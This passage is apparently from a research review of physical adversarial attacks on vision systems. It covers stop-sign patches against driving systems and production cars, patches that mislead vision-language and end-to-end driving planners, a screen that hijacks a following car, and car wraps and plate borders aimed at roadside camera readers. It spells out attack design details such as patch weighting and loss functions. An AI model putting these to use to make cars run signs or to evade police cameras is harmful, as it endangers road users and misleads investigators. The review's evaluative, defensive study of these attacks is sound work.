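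The digital results are consistent with this weakness. Against adaptive attacks, the combined defence kept AP at 88% for a square patch and 70% for clothing with an unrestricted pattern, but only 55% for camouflage clothing limited to four colours. Its average AP over four kinds of attack was still 69%, compared with 47% for the best earlier defence. The combined defence takes 57 milliseconds per image, while the detector alone takes 23.

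For the physical test, Zhang and colleagues used videos of three people wearing two kinds of adversarial clothing, indoors and outdoors. For each kind of clothing, they took 192 frames, 32 from each of six videos. The clothing was designed to attack an undefended Faster R-CNN, so this was not an adaptive attack.

| Defence | AP, unrestricted pattern | AP, camouflage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 6% |
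| LGS | 0.4% | 99% |
| NAPGuard | 13% | 5% |
| Jedi | 80% | 93% |
| Spectral decomposition alone | 86% | 19% |
| Adversarial training alone | 99% | 100% |
| Spectral decomposition and adversarial training | 100% | 100% |

The perfect score is little evidence of what spectral decomposition contributes, because adversarial training had already solved the problem. It's also unclear how much of that success came from the adversarial part of the training, because the test didn't include an ordinary retraining control like the one Lovisotto and colleagues used.

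LGS was useless against one kind of clothing and almost perfect against the other, while spectral decomposition alone had the opposite results. NAPGuard, one of the best defences in the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, did little against either. It was built to find a patch with a border, and a fully patterned shirt has no such border within the wearer's outline.

### Car roofs seen from above

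A detector can also learn to ignore patches, which removes the need to find them. *ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to cameras that look down on cars, where an attacker may put a patch on a car's roof to hide the car. Operators of these cameras often have only a few hundred labelled pictures of the site, too few for ordinary adversarial training.

ARMOR blacks out everything outside the boxes that people have already drawn around the cars, so that the detector learns from the car itself. It also puts a square of random noise on each car to get the detector used to a patch on the roof. A detector trained only on such pictures tends to report anything that isn't black as a car, so ARMOR mixes the original pictures back in during the last phase.

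The main test used 843 images from a camera above a side street, 780 for training and 63 for testing. Wang and colleagues measured the detector's average confidence score for the cars. The usual threshold for reporting a car is 0.5. They then fixed printed patches to real car roofs.

| Detector | No patch | Transfer patch, digital | Transfer patch, printed | Adaptive patch, digital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
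| No training on the site | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Ordinary training on the site | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| ARMOR | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.62 |

The digital and printed results for the transfer patch agree closely, and the three detectors rank in the same order in both. But nobody printed an adaptive patch. When Wang and colleagues varied the adaptive attack digitally, the strongest version reduced ARMOR's average confidence to 0.48, just below the threshold.

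On motion-blurred pictures, ARMOR scored higher than ordinary training when there was a printed patch (0.59 against 0.23) but lower when there was none (0.65 against 0.95). Scores varied widely around that 0.65 average, so ARMOR would probably miss a fair number of cars without a patch.

These results also show that a detector can have a high AP and still miss most cars. Under the adaptive attack, the detector with ordinary training had an AP of 95%, but its average confidence in the cars was 0.14, so at the usual threshold it would have missed most of them. AP depends on whether real cars score higher than everything else in the picture, and they can do so even when nearly all of them score below the threshold.

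### Whether digital rankings survive printing

The evidence is mixed and comes from small tests. The ranking of the three detectors in the ARMOR study stayed the same, but the differences between them were large. Most of the better defences in the benchmark also remained effective against printed patches, so Zheng and colleagues concluded that digital performance generally carries over. However, one of the top three defences fell well down the ranking, which is a high error rate for an operator choosing among them.

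If LGS can go from useless to nearly perfect when the same people change clothes, as it did in the clothing test, there may be no single physical ranking of defences for a digital ranking to predict. Each physical ranking would have to be limited to a particular kind of pattern, distance and light.

Digital tests are better at finding weaknesses than at identifying the best defence. A defence that fails against an adaptive attack in a digital test has a known flaw, even if printing would make the flaw harder to exploit. But a defence that does well digitally may still fail in print. PAD resisted adaptive attacks best, then failed in printed tests because it blacked out people. A short trial on the operator's own camera, including people without patches, could have revealed that problem.

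None of these three physical tests used patterns computed to defeat the defence being tested, so their results apply to attackers who print an existing design. No one has yet repeated the adaptive tests, in which the defences differed most, with a printed patch at several distances and in changing light.

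## Traffic signs in simulation and in four production cars

Most of the tests described so far counted the frames in which a vision model made a mistake. Two studies of traffic signs measured how often such mistakes led to a system-level effect, such as a missed stop. One tested a complete driving system in a simulator, and the other tested cars on sale in the United States.

### Five attacks that never made a simulated car run a stop sign

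Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether stop-sign attacks from earlier papers would make a self-driving car run the sign. They tested five combinations of three hiding attacks and four detectors. The attacks were RP2 (2018), FTE (2022) and the one by Zhao and colleagues. The attack code was not public, so the researchers rebuilt RP2 and FTE and printed sign images that Zhao and colleagues had shared.

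The researchers set up the full-size printed signs beside a real road on sunny days and filmed them from 45 metres down to 4 metres. They measured how often each detector found the sign in each of nine distance ranges. They then simulated a car driving towards a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph, using a map of San Francisco. The simulator supplied perfect detections of the sign, and the researchers deleted some of them at random to match the rates from the road. If an attack had hidden the sign in 60% of frames in one range, each simulated detection in that range had a 60% chance of being deleted.

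The attacks hid the sign in 5% to 71% of frames, averaged over the nine ranges. The car made ten runs from different starting positions for each combination and speed, and no attack made it cross the stop line. This result covers only speeds at which the car also stopped reliably for a clean sign, which for YOLO v2, the oldest detector, appears to have been only 25 mph.

The 71% overstates the patch's effect. It is the result for RP2 against YOLO v2, which never detected even a clean sign from more than 20 metres away. Scoring the clean sign the same way gives an "attack success rate" of 66%, so the patch added only about five percentage points. Between 10 and 20 metres, YOLO v2 detected the patched sign slightly more often than the clean one.

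### How tracking, planning and braking absorbed the errors

A self-driving system passes its detections through several more steps before it brakes. A tracker keeps a list of objects and predicts where each one should appear next. It adds an object after several detections in a row and removes it after several misses in a row (four and six in Apollo, Baidu's driving system). A planner uses the list to work out where the car has to stop, and a controller applies the brakes. Once a sign is on the list, the detector can miss it for a few frames without changing the plan.

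The last moment for braking depends on the car's speed *v* and its deceleration *a*:

$$d_{\text{brake}} = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

With hard braking at 6 m/s², a car needs about 10 metres to stop from 25 mph, 15 metres from 30 mph and 20 metres from 35 mph. An attack therefore has to keep the sign off the tracker's list until the car is closer than its stopping distance and can no longer stop in time. Hiding the sign after that point, or at distances where the detector wouldn't have found it, doesn't help the attacker.

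The five attacks were weakest at the distances that mattered. At 30 mph, for example, the car had to register the sign while it was still more than 15 metres away. Between 20 and 15 metres, YOLO v3 detected a clean sign in every frame and missed the sign carrying Zhao and colleagues' attack in 9.6% of frames. With Apollo's settings, the tracker would drop the sign only after six misses in a row. If misses are independent, the chance of missing the sign in any particular six frames is less than one in a million.

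### What random deletion and hard braking leave out

When a real car approaches a sign, neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so missed detections tend to come in runs. Wang and colleagues deleted detections at random, which breaks up these runs and helps the tracker keep following the sign. Their simulation may therefore underestimate the harm from weak attacks.

For strong attacks, the bias goes the other way. If an attack hides the sign in 94% of frames, random deletion scatters the remaining detections, so the tracker almost never gets the four in a row it needs to add the sign. On a real road, those detections might all come within half a second, when glare washes out the patch, and that could be enough for the car to stop. Feeding continuous video from each drive into the tracker would have avoided both biases.

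The absence of violations also depended on hard braking. When the researchers reduced the deceleration to 3.4 m/s², the car needed 36 metres to stop from 35 mph. At that speed, it ran the sign under the original FTE attack on YOLO v5 in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with those of Autoware, another driving system. The comparison didn't include a clean sign, which YOLO v5 detected in only a quarter of frames between 35 and 40 metres, so the gentle braking alone may have caused some of these violations.

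### Attacks redesigned around the braking distance

Knowing why the attacks had failed, Wang and colleagues made two changes to how an attacker computes the patch and called the new method SysAdv. The first change concerns how large the sign appears. A sign of width *L* at distance *D* is *s* pixels wide in a camera with focal length *f*. If the car travels at a constant speed *v* and the camera takes *η* frames a second, the number of frames at each size follows from the geometry:

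$$s = \frac{fL}{D}, \qquad \text{frames per pixel of width} = \frac{\eta f L}{v s^2}$$

A car therefore records four times as many frames with the sign about 50 pixels wide as with the sign about 100 pixels wide. Earlier attackers gave every size equal weight, which put too much effort into close-up views. SysAdv weights each size *s* by 1/*s*². The second change limits the calculation to distances between the shortest braking distance and the furthest distance at which the detector finds a clean sign.

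The researchers printed the new patches, measured them outdoors and repeated the simulation. Each percentage in the table comes from ten runs.

| Attack and detector | Speed | Violations, original patch | Violations, SysAdv patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLO v2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
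| FTE, YOLO v5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

The two changes together raised the violation rate by about 70 percentage points on average. Either change alone raised it by only 20 to 28 points. The protection in the original test therefore depended on attackers not considering the rest of the car.

Slower cars were harder to attack because they could detect the sign later and still stop. At 25 mph, the new FTE patch had to keep the sign hidden until the car was about 10 metres away, but between 15 and 10 metres it hid the sign from YOLO v5 in only 4% of frames. The researchers had to adjust the patch further, making its pattern smoother, to get even one violation in ten runs.

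Ordinary system design also gave less protection to pedestrians than to stop signs. In the same simulator, an existing adversarial T-shirt led to collisions in 47% of runs, and a version redesigned with SysAdv led to collisions in 82%. The published comparison has no plain-shirt control, so it doesn't show how often the car would have hit the pedestrian anyway. All of these attacks assumed full access to the detector, which an attacker wouldn't normally have with a commercial car.

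### The redesigned patch on a real road, with a defence

In *AdROD*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) later printed a SysAdv patch, fixed it to a stop sign on a private road and drove a camera towards it from 20 metres away. Without a defence, their YOLO detector missed the sign in 78% of frames between 12 and 8 metres and in every frame between 8 and 4 metres. But the patch had no effect between 20 and 12 metres, where the camera couldn't capture enough of its pattern. A car travelling at 25 mph with a 20-frame-a-second camera would have had about 14 clear frames in that range, enough to register the sign and brake. A patch designed for one camera's critical range can evidently fail to cover another's.

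AdROD, the defence that Wu and colleagues were testing, uses the tracker to flag possible attacks. In its on-demand version, the car runs its usual detector until a tracked object disappears for three frames in a row. The software then generates up to ten variants of the detector, each with slightly different random changes to its weights and input, and uses them to look for the missing object. A patch computed for one detector should fail against at least some of the variants. On the private road, the on-demand version reduced the average attack success rate to 5.8% of frames, and a version that ran ten variants on every frame reduced it to 2.5%.

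A simulated car connected to the detector began to brake after three detections within a short period, two of them consecutive. The undefended car missed more stops as its speed rose from 20 to 40 km/h. With the on-demand version, the car rarely missed a stop, and only at 40 km/h, because the faster approach sometimes left too few frames to start tracking the sign before the attack took effect. Any alarm that relies on a tracked object disappearing has this limitation, because it cannot detect an attack that hides the sign from the start.

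In digital tests of the always-on version, an attacker who knew everything except the random numbers raised the attack's success rate from about 20% to 26% of frames. Wu and colleagues report no such test of the on-demand version, where an attacker could target the trigger instead.

Few other recent studies measure what the vehicle does. *RACF* (2026) describes trials that count as successful only if the car brakes and stops at a safe distance. D'Urso, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection*, put printed patches on a stop sign in front of a small, stationary test car and recorded only the detector's confidence. The large patches lowered confidence by 0.32 to 0.36 at 30 centimetres and by almost nothing at 90 centimetres. At 60 centimetres, a plain black square of the same size lowered confidence more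 than any of the optimized patches. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* includes a test with patches on trucks in a driving simulator, but scores only the detector's output.

### Thirty combinations on a car park roof

Some of the researchers behind the 2023 simulation then tested real cars. For *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all different models that read traffic signs and show them to the driver. They agreed with the manufacturers not to identify the cars, which they call C1 to C4, but say that all four are among these five: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

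The test used hiding attacks on stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. One car could read only stop signs, two could read only speed limit signs and one could read both, which gave five pairings of car and sign. The researchers rebuilt RP2, FTE and the attack of Zhao and colleagues. They computed each attack on two freely available detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, rather than on the cars' own systems, so all were transfer attacks. Three attacks, two source detectors and five pairings made 30 combinations.

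The tests took place on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons, at 25,000 to 30,000 lux. Each car drove past the sign three times for each combination, starting about 50 metres away and travelling at 5 mph, the speed limit on the roof. An attack succeeded if the dashboard failed to show a stop sign before the car passed it, or a speed limit as the car passed the sign, which is when the new limit takes effect.

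All the cars displayed the clean signs every time. In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack failed in all three runs. In the other two, it succeeded in all three, so the overall success rate was 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for the same attacks transferred between laboratory models.

These two averages measure different things, since the original papers mostly scored frames and the car test scored whole drives. The ranking of the attacks also changed. RP2 had the lowest transfer rate in the original papers, 18.9%, but one version of it worked every time on one car. FTE had the highest, 89.8%, and its developers had reported success against a commercial vehicle, but it failed on all four cars. A high transfer rate between laboratory models therefore did not reliably predict success on a production car.

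Three runs per combination leave a lot of uncertainty. By the calculation behind the rule of three, an attack that fails all three times could still have a true success rate as high as 63%, and one that succeeds all three times could have a rate as low as 37%. Wang and colleagues argue that more runs would probably have changed little, because the car already had many opportunities to detect the sign on each drive. Thirty runs per combination would have taken at least ten hours per car, and the light would have changed during that time.

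The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading cars sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is generous because it includes all sales of the five brands, one of which they didn't test, and assumes that a single model represents every car a brand sells.

### Signs that stay in memory until the car passes them

The researchers suspected that the cars stored signs for much longer than a tracker would. To check, they parked each car, showed it a clean sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and then drove past the place where the sign had been. Three of the four cars behaved as if the sign were still there. C2 kept displaying the stop sign until the car had passed the spot, and C2, C3 and C4 displayed the speed limit when they reached it. This happened in every run, even after 60 seconds. C1 never retained the sign.

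Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorization. The system stores a sign and its location until the car has passed the sign, whereas an ordinary tracker usually drops an object within three seconds. The design makes sense even without attackers, since a truck may block the view of a sign that still applies.

Memory changes how often an attack has to work. A hiding attack has to succeed at every opportunity the car has to detect the sign, whereas an appearing attack has to succeed only once. If there are *m* independent opportunities, and the attack works at each with probability *h* for hiding or *a* for appearing, its chances over the whole drive are:

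$$P_{\text{hide}} = h^m, \qquad P_{\text{appear}} = 1-(1-a)^m$$

If a car with this kind of memory has ten opportunities to detect a sign, an attack that hides the sign 90% of the time at each one succeeds over the whole drive only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), because it must work at all ten. An attack that makes a false sign appear 10% of the time at each opportunity succeeds about 65% of the time, because it has to work only once. The appearing attack is therefore the greater threat to such a car, even though the hiding attack's success rate per frame is nine times as high.

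Independence matters as much here as in the simulator. If the light and the angle hardly change, the opportunities tend to have the same outcome, and there are in effect fewer than ten. In the extreme case they all share one outcome, and the rates return to 90% and 10%. A real drive should fall somewhere between that case and full independence.

A car has more opportunities to detect a sign when it approaches slowly. The researchers found that one second was long enough for a car to store a sign. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph, but only about three seconds at 35 mph. A hiding attack has to work at every opportunity, so with one opportunity per second, an attack that works 90% of the time at each would succeed on 10% of drives at 5 mph and 73% at 35 mph. The slow drives on the roof may therefore have made the hiding attacks look weaker than they would be on a street.

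Wang and colleagues also applied a fuller version of the formula, which lets the success rate vary with distance, to printed signs they had filmed outdoors. The three hiding attacks, transferred to six laboratory models, worked in 39% of frames on average, which the formula converts to 13% of drives. For the appearing attack of Zhao and colleagues, the formula gives 64% of drives. Both per-drive rates are calculated, and the researchers did not test an appearing attack on the four cars.

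The formula is also better suited to a dashboard display than to braking. It counts a hiding attack as a failure if the system detects the sign at any point within the last 30 metres. But a car doing 25 mph needs about 10 metres to stop, so detecting a stop sign from 5 metres away would be too late. This hardly mattered in the rooftop tests, which were run at 5 mph.

### Whether memory protected the four cars

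Wang and colleagues call spatial memorization one potential major factor in the low success rate. The results for each car don't establish this.

| Car | Sign | Keeps signs in memory | Runs in which an attack hid the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | No | 0 of 18 |
| C2 | Stop | Yes | 6 of 18 |
| C2 | Speed limit | Yes | 0 of 18 |
| C3 | Speed limit | Yes | 0 of 18 |
| C4 | Speed limit | Yes | 0 of 18 |

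The memory does not seem to be the main protection, because C1, the only car without it, resisted every attack, while both successful combinations were against C2's stop-sign reader, which has it. The cars also differ in their cameras, models and training data, and any of these could explain why patterns computed on other detectors didn't work. Bright sunlight may have helped all four cars resist the attacks, as it helped the defences in the tests of printed patches.

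Memory may have turned some partial successes on C2, C3 and C4 into failures. Finding out would require a frame-by-frame record of each car's detector output, or a car whose memory the researchers could switch off. The successes on C2 do show that memory doesn't stop an attack that keeps a sign hidden for the whole approach.

On a car with memory, a weak detection system could reduce hiding attacks considerably but do little against false signs. As Wang and colleagues point out, a defence against hiding attacks needs to work only once before the car passes the sign, while a defence against appearing attacks has to work every time. Suppose a detection system lowers a hiding attack's success at each of ten opportunities from 90% to 70%. The attack's success rate per drive then falls from 35% to 3%. Halving an appearing attack's success at each opportunity, from 10% to 5%, lowers its rate per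 drive only from 65% to 40%.

### Planners that go straight from images to a path

The cars and simulators in these tests treated a stop sign as a separate object that software can track and store. Newer driving systems often have no separate step for identifying objects. An end-to-end planner is a single trained model that takes in camera images and produces the path the car should follow over the next few seconds.

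In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) attacked four planners that choose from a fixed set of candidate paths. Each planner converts the images into a map-like overhead view, scores each candidate and selects the one with the highest score. A patch only needs to raise an unsafe path's score slightly above the safe path's, and none of the four planners has a separate check on the selected path.

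The researchers computed one patch for each planner, with full access to that planner, and inserted the patch digitally into recorded driving scenes. The patch covered half of a nearby vehicle's outline. They measured how often the planner's chosen path brought the car within a dangerously short time of a collision. As a control, they repeated the test with a patch of random texture.

| Planner | Unsafe time to collision, no patch | Random patch | Optimized patch |
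|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 4.9% | 7.1% | 22.8% |
| GTRS-DP | 9.5% | 9.3% | 10.9% |
| GTRS-Aug | 2.7% | 2.6% | 8.5% |
| GTRS-Dense | 0.8% | 1.0% | 2.6% |

DiffusionDrive's collision rate also rose, from 1.3% to 13.6%. The other three planners were less affected, GTRS-DP barely at all, so the danger depends a good deal on the planner. GTRS-Dense, which had the lowest rate under attack, scores each path separately for risks such as collision and leaving the road. That may help protect it, but GTRS-Aug also uses several safety scores and its unsafe rate tripled.

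These percentages aren't comparable with the violation rates for stop signs. The benchmark scores a single planned path from each recorded moment, and other traffic doesn't react to it. A real car would make a new plan a fraction of a second later, from a slightly different position, and might recover. Frequent replanning could limit the effect of brief errors, much as a tracker does. It would help less if the patch stayed on the vehicle ahead and shifted each new plan in the same direction.

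### Driving models that use language

Vision-language driving models describe a scene in words and recommend an action. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, tested three of them in the CARLA driving simulator. They put one patch on a bus shelter near a pedestrian crossing and another on a motorway billboard. They computed each patch from the model's answers to about 6,000 queries, without access to its inner workings.

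The models recommended the attacker's unsafe action, such as accelerating towards a pedestrian, in 74% to 76% of sampled frames. Without an attack, they gave inappropriate recommendations in 4% to 6% of frames. The unsafe advice typically lasted six to eight consecutive samples, taken half a second apart. Fernandez and colleagues conclude that a rule requiring agreement across three to five frames would not have stopped these attacks.

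If the reported timing is right, the errors lasted three seconds or more, long enough to outlast most trackers. But at 85 km/h, a car reaches a billboard 3.4 seconds after it becomes visible at 80 metres. That leaves time for about seven samples, yet the researchers report taking 8 to 12 in each trial. They measured the advice, not the car's movements, and report no control with an ordinary advertisement or a random pattern.

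One model, LeapVAD, recommended the unsafe action in 68% of frames at the crossing, although its descriptions still included the pedestrian or the crossing in 48%. Both must have happened in at least 16% of frames. A simple check for advice that contradicts the model's own description could flag some of the unsafe recommendations, but it would miss those where the description was also wrong.

### A display that corrects its own mistakes

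Both system designs that absorbed errors in the older tests relied on the attack failing at least briefly. *Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack meant to prevent these brief failures. A car with a screen on its back drives about 12 metres ahead of the victim car. A rear camera records how the victim moves, and software switches the screen between patches that steer it left, right or straight ahead. If the victim begins to turn back towards its planned route, the screen shows a patch that steers it the other way.

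The JackZebra attack aims to lead the victim to a different destination without a crash. In the CARLA simulator, it succeeded on 34 of 39 routes against each of two driving systems: SimLingo, a vision-language model, and TCP, an end-to-end planner without a language model. The success rate fell as the number of junctions rose from one to three, since each junction gave the victim another chance to return to its route. Sun and colleagues also made the attack work indoors with toy cars and a phone as the screen, but they have not tested it on a full-size vehicle.

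Most failures came from simulator crashes, traffic lights that separated the two cars, and roads too narrow for the manoeuvre. Across 14 combinations of weather and light on one route, the attack also fell short in heavy rain at noon and at sunset, and when a low sun reflected off the screen.

They tried one defence, the smoothing method LGS, which took only about 10 milliseconds per frame. It reduced successful hijackings from 13 of 14 routes to 9 of 14. In the four additional failed hijackings, the victim still followed at least 98% of the attacker's route before drifting away. LGS therefore prevented some arrivals at the exact destination but hardly shortened the time the attacker was in control. Four changed outcomes are also too few to rule out ordinary variation between runs.

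The older protection does not work against this attack, at least in simulation. The attacked car made new plans throughout the drive, but the patch stayed in view and influenced each one. A monitor for erratic driving would also have had little to detect, because the car braked hard less often under attack than on the same routes without an attack.

A check using the car's existing satellite positioning receiver might work better. JackZebra takes the victim car down the wrong street, so software that compared the car's position with its planned route could alert the passenger or stop the car without analysing the screen. Sun and colleagues did not test such a check, so it is unknown how quickly it would respond or how many ordinary detours would set it off.

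## Patterned cars and roadside cameras

Drivers who object to roadside cameras put the pattern on their own cars, whereas attackers in the driving tests tried to mislead a camera inside a car. The drivers' main target in the United States is Flock Safety, which rents out cameras that log passing vehicles and lets police search the records. The network has at least 135,000 cameras, according to Whittaker (2026) in *Vigilantism comes for Flock*.

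In a 2025 video transcribed by Coconote, the musician and technologist Benn Jordan explains how licence plate readers work. One model finds the plate, and a second reads its characters. If the second model's confidence is high enough, the system stores the number with the time and place. Flock says its system can also identify a vehicle's make, model, colour, damage and decals, according to Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota And Flock’s Cameras Couldn’t Tell*. A driver who defeats only the plate reading may therefore still leave a searchable record, a point Schneier (2026) makes in the title *Flock Cameras Can Surveil Cars Without License Plates*.

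### The wrapped Yaris

Bill Swearingen, a security researcher from Kansas City, presented his noRecognition project at the Def Con hacking conference on 7 August 2026. He and the car channel Donut Media had covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in a computed pattern and driven it past a Flock camera. TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We proved it was effective." Bitdefender reports that the camera recorded the car but its detection software logged nothing, and that the wheels were a problem.

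Donut Media's video, which Carscoops (2026) described in September, shows a weaker result. The camera classified the unwrapped Yaris as a vehicle with more than 90% confidence. It still detected the car after the team wrapped the body, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only when the team also covered the windows, which blocked the driver's view through them.

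Vehicle detection failed, so the test doesn't show whether the pattern disrupts plate reading. None of these accounts gives the number of passes, the distance, the speed or the light, so there is no success rate to compare with those from other tests. They also don't mention a control with plain vinyl over the body and windows. Covering the windows in any colour might have lowered the camera's confidence, because windows are one of the features that make a car look like a car.

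Swearingen says the camera saves a picture only if it detects a car with at least 75% confidence. If so, the wrap had to lower confidence by only about 15 percentage points. The testers could also see the confidence score, which a driver passing a police camera can't. They probably had some control over the camera, which would make this a staged test of a commercial product rather than evidence from a camera in ordinary service.

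### What 31 million digital tests establish

Swearingen's other evidence comes from a computer search. His software generates a pattern, runs detection models on it and adjusts the pattern if they still recognize the object. Fast Company's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026) reports that he has run about 31 million of these tests, all of them digital. That total reflects how long he has searched and doesn't measure how often a printed pattern works.

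He also says he has beaten all 11 open-source models he tested. But he told Fast Company that he is still looking for "that one pattern that works across many models at once", so he must have used different patterns on at least some of them. A driver can't choose which model a roadside camera runs, so a pattern that works on only one model is much less useful.

The 11 models also provide little evidence about cars. hamradio.my's *DarkCogswell* (2026), a second-hand summary of Swearingen's research, lists five that detect people, four that detect faces and two that match faces to identities. In simulated tests of clothing, patterns hid the wearer from a person detector taken from a commercial camera in 148 of 240 trials (61.7%). The project compares each pattern with a solid black garment of the same size, the kind of control missing from the accounts of the car test. The summary gives no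 result for the black garment in those 240 trials, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the patterns themselves.

### Patterns on and around the plate

Jordan attacked the license plate instead of the whole car. He superimposed plates with small marks on traffic images and sorted the results by whether two recognition models missed the plate, misread it or read it correctly. He planned to train a model on these results to generate marks invisible to people. He released software, *PlateShapez*, that produces such datasets by adding random shapes, noise and texture to pictures of plates.

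To test the patterns physically, Jordan printed some on clear adhesive sheets, stuck them to a custom plate and drove past his own cameras at 12 mph and at car park speeds. He had built a reader with a camera matching the daytime one in a police-car unit, and he tested four recognition programs, including one from Rekor, a Flock competitor, but not Flock's own. Some patterns caused misreadings, and others kept the software from registering a plate at all. Jordan says that "not all of them passed the test" but many did, and he gives no counts.

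Later descriptions go further than Jordan's evidence. *The Sticker That Blinds Flock's AI* (2026), by DeFlockILM, a campaign against the cameras, describes a near-invisible pattern that leaves the plate perfectly readable to people. In the video, however, Jordan says the printed sheets are for testing patterns and the invisible version is still a goal.

The best measurements come from a printed border around the plate, which Kalidasu and Ganapathy (2026), in *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates*, tested on the open-source reader fast-alpr. They had full access to the model and designed the border for one car and one plate. It cost less than $100, and commercial AI coding tools wrote all the software. The calculation minimizes a total loss:

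$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{det}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{OCR}}}{2} + 2.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{TV}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{det}} \approx -\frac{\mathrm{IoU}(A,B)}{c}$$

Here *A* is the area inside the border's outer edge, *B* is the box the detector draws, IoU measures their overlap, and *c* is the detector's confidence. The first term therefore favours a box that encloses the whole border and low confidence in that box. The second term falls as the character reader's output approaches a false number the attacker has chosen. The third penalizes sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, because printing would lose them.

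Kalidasu and Ganapathy made one border to prevent correct readings and another to make the reader return a number that differed from the real one by two characters. They photographed the car from a grid of positions up to about 15 metres away, in four kinds of light. They also used a drone in full sun.

| Condition | Change in correct readings, first border | Images read as the chosen false number, second border |
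|---|---|---|
| Inserted digitally | −72.5% | 15.9% |
| Printed, all images | −49.2% | 13.8% |
| Printed, best light | −60.0% (full sun) | 17.8% (dusk) |
| Printed, night with flash | +35% | – |

The first border backfired at night because licence plates reflect a flash strongly and the matte paper did not. The border still drew the detector's box to the right place, and the plate reader could then read the bright characters. Jordan explains that police cameras use an infrared flash at night, with an exposure so short that little except the plate shows up. A paper border might have almost no effect on such a camera. Kalidasu and Ganapathy suggest printing on reflective material, but they did not test reflective borders or an infrared camera.

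The control was a car with no border, so the results don't show how much effect a plain or random border would have had. The digital tests suggest it might have had a fair amount. Leaving out either the smoothness term or the adjustment for perspective roughly doubled the number of correct readings, but these poorly optimized borders still cut them by more than 40% compared with no border.

These rates are also per image, so if a reader photographs each car several times, the border could hide a car on far fewer than half of its passes. The false number is more worrying, since a single wrong reading could match a stolen car and send police after someone else. Jordan cites a reader error in Aurora, Colorado, unrelated to any attack, that led police to hold a mother and her children at gunpoint. The family received a $1.9 million settlement.

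### What operators could do

Flock does not appear to have said publicly whether it retrains its models on such patterns or tries to detect them. Its chief executive, Garrett Langley, has responded to a cruder attack, the destruction of cameras. In OPB's *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (2026), he says that vandals are committing a felony and that people with concerns should go to their city council.

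A simple response to the wrap would be to lower the confidence threshold. If the wrapped Yaris scored 60%, for example, a threshold of 50% would catch it. The camera would also save more pictures of things that aren't cars, but an extra picture does much less harm than a car braking for no reason. None of the accounts includes the wrapped car's score, so it is unclear how far the threshold would have to fall.

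Swearingen keeps his strongest patterns offline so that camera operators can't use them for retraining. He also plans to generate a separate pattern for each garment he sells, so a list of known patterns would soon be out of date. But any pattern used on a road passes in front of the operator's cameras. The operator can review a missed car later, or train on it, only if the camera saved footage of it. Bitdefender says the camera recorded the Yaris, but Swearingen's account of the threshold implies that a camera saves no picture when its confidence is below 75%.

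A search for small patches would be poorly suited to a pattern that covers the whole car. Radar or a wire loop in the road might do better, because either can count cars whatever their colour, and the system could raise an alarm when a counted car has no matching picture. Carscoops says Flock's cameras already use wheels and heat as well as overall shape, which may be why wrapping the body wasn't enough to avoid detection.

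Operators also benefit from having many cameras, because a driver who wants to hide a whole journey has to fool every camera on the route. Similarly, an attack on a stop sign has to work every time the car could detect the sign. A single detection can also undo much of the wrap's benefit, because a Yaris covered in a unique, garish pattern is unusually easy to describe and search for.

For the plate border, Kalidasu and Ganapathy suggest compressing and then sharpening each image, or limiting unusually strong activity inside the network. Jordan doubts that blurring and sharpening would suit plate readers, which have to preserve the exact characters. Neither side tested its view.

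In 2023, NtechLab tested its recognition software on a video from Cap_able, an Italian maker of patterned clothing, and said the software had found every face, according to Biometric Update's *Designers take on facial recognition with adversarial fashion*. NtechLab had an obvious interest in that result, and Cap_able had not necessarily designed its patterns for NtechLab's software. But customers can't choose which software they encounter either. Schneier (2026), in *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, sees no reason to trust these products without serious testing.

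### What plate laws can reach

North Carolina requires license plates to be legible and unobstructed, and DeFlockILM warns its supporters that an adversarial sticker is almost certainly illegal there. Florida may also be strict. A video shared on Hacker News in late 2025 is titled *Benn Jordan’s flock camera jammer will send you to jail in Florida*.

Kalidasu and Ganapathy designed their border to stay within Texas law. The state prohibits coverings and stickers that interfere with reading a plate, and courts have held that a frame can be illegal if it covers any of the plate's text. The border sits behind the plate and covers none of it, so they argue that it is legal. No court has ruled on their design. They chose to stay within the law because police may have little power to stop an attack that is legal, which would leave the defence to software.

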